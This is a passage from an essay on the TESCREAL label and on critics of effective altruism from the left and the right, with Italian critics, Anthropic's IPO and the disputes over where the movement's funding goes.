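Torres and Timnit Gebru have an answer to this. They argue that these quarrels take place within one family of beliefs, which they named TESCREAL in 2023. The letters stand for:

- transhumanism, the belief that we should use technology to enhance human beings, with indefinitely long lives or new senses such as echolocation
- extropianism, an optimistic and largely libertarian form of transhumanism from the 1990s
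- singularitarianism, the expectation that AI will begin to improve itself and soon far surpass us
- cosmism, the hope of spreading intelligent life through space
- rationalism, here the online community that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason better
- effective altruism
- longtermism.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan asks whether the label is informative and objects that it lumps together groups that oppose one another. The history of OpenAI supports Brennan. Yudkowsky, a rationalist, wants governments to stop the work that Altman does. Someone who knew only that the label covers both men could not predict that they disagree about the most important question either faces.

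The label is more useful as intellectual history. The same people often moved between these groups, and most of them believe that technology could change the human condition beyond recognition. Altman believes this too. In June 2025 he published the essay "The Gentle Singularity", and Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* accuses him of a "messianic mission" to bring the singularity about. A critic could fairly call him a singularitarian, but that does not make him an effective altruist or a longtermist.

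Some critics think the disagreements are too shallow to matter. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* treats both effective altruism and effective accelerationism as a thin philosophical veneer over the industry's old impulses. Doda writes that both come from exclusive circles and put the future in the hands of self-appointed gurus, so the difference seems negligible to her. She has a point about who holds power. But effective altruists ask for regulation, outside evaluators and sometimes a halt to training, while effective accelerationists fight all of these, so a government's laws would be very different depending on which group it followed.

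### Signorelli among Italian critics

Signorelli's article is part of a small body of Italian criticism. Chiusi's 2023 book concentrates on Musk. Musk calls for rules on AI, but Chiusi complains that he was absent from the debate over the European law and ignored campaigns against algorithmic discrimination and biometric surveillance. Quaderni d’altri tempi presents Doda's 2024 book as a reply to MacAskill. Doda is more concerned with class, and argues that philanthropy lets the rich choose which problems count without questioning how they became rich. Like Signorelli, she compares longtermism to religion, calling it a "parareligious" philosophy.

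### The dispute in late 2026

Effective altruism now has critics on the right as well as the left. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (September 2026), an EFE news agency report published by ABC Color, said that the Trump administration considered the movement a catastrophist and sectarian "farce" that threatened America's lead over China. The administration's word is close to Signorelli's, but it objects that effective altruists hold AI back, while he mostly complains in his writing on technology that nobody restrained the companies enough.

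Torres makes nearly the opposite charge. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), Torres calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and predicts that its stock-market listing will bring the movement billions of dollars. Both accusations could be true, since the same movement can pay for research on the dangers of AI and supply people to a company that builds it. But Torres's description of Anthropic is too simple. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism".

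Critics also disagree with the movement about where its money goes. In reply to critics, MacAskill listed Open Philanthropy's grants for 2017, which included $118 million (42% of the total) for global health and development and $43 million (15%) for risks from advanced AI. On those figures, effective altruism was not mainly about AI. The figures are nine years old, however. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that the money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. It mentions that Manifund, a fundraising body in the movement, recently hired Caroline Ellison, who ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm and was convicted of fraud. The hiring caused an uproar, but one appointment is weak evidence of how the movement spends its money.

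In *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, Elizabeth Scharpf (2026) accuses the technology industry of using effective altruism to clean up its reputation, and reminds effective altruists that they did not invent cost-effective philanthropy. In *Qu’est-ce que l’altruisme efficace ?*, Louis Puel (2026) calls effective altruism the most influential and least known philosophy of the AI revolution.

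How influential effective altruism remains will depend partly on Anthropic's founders. One of them, Dario Amodei, wrote in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that they had all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Torres's prediction will come true if much of that money goes to causes the movement favours, but the pledge doesn't require them to give it to effective altruists.
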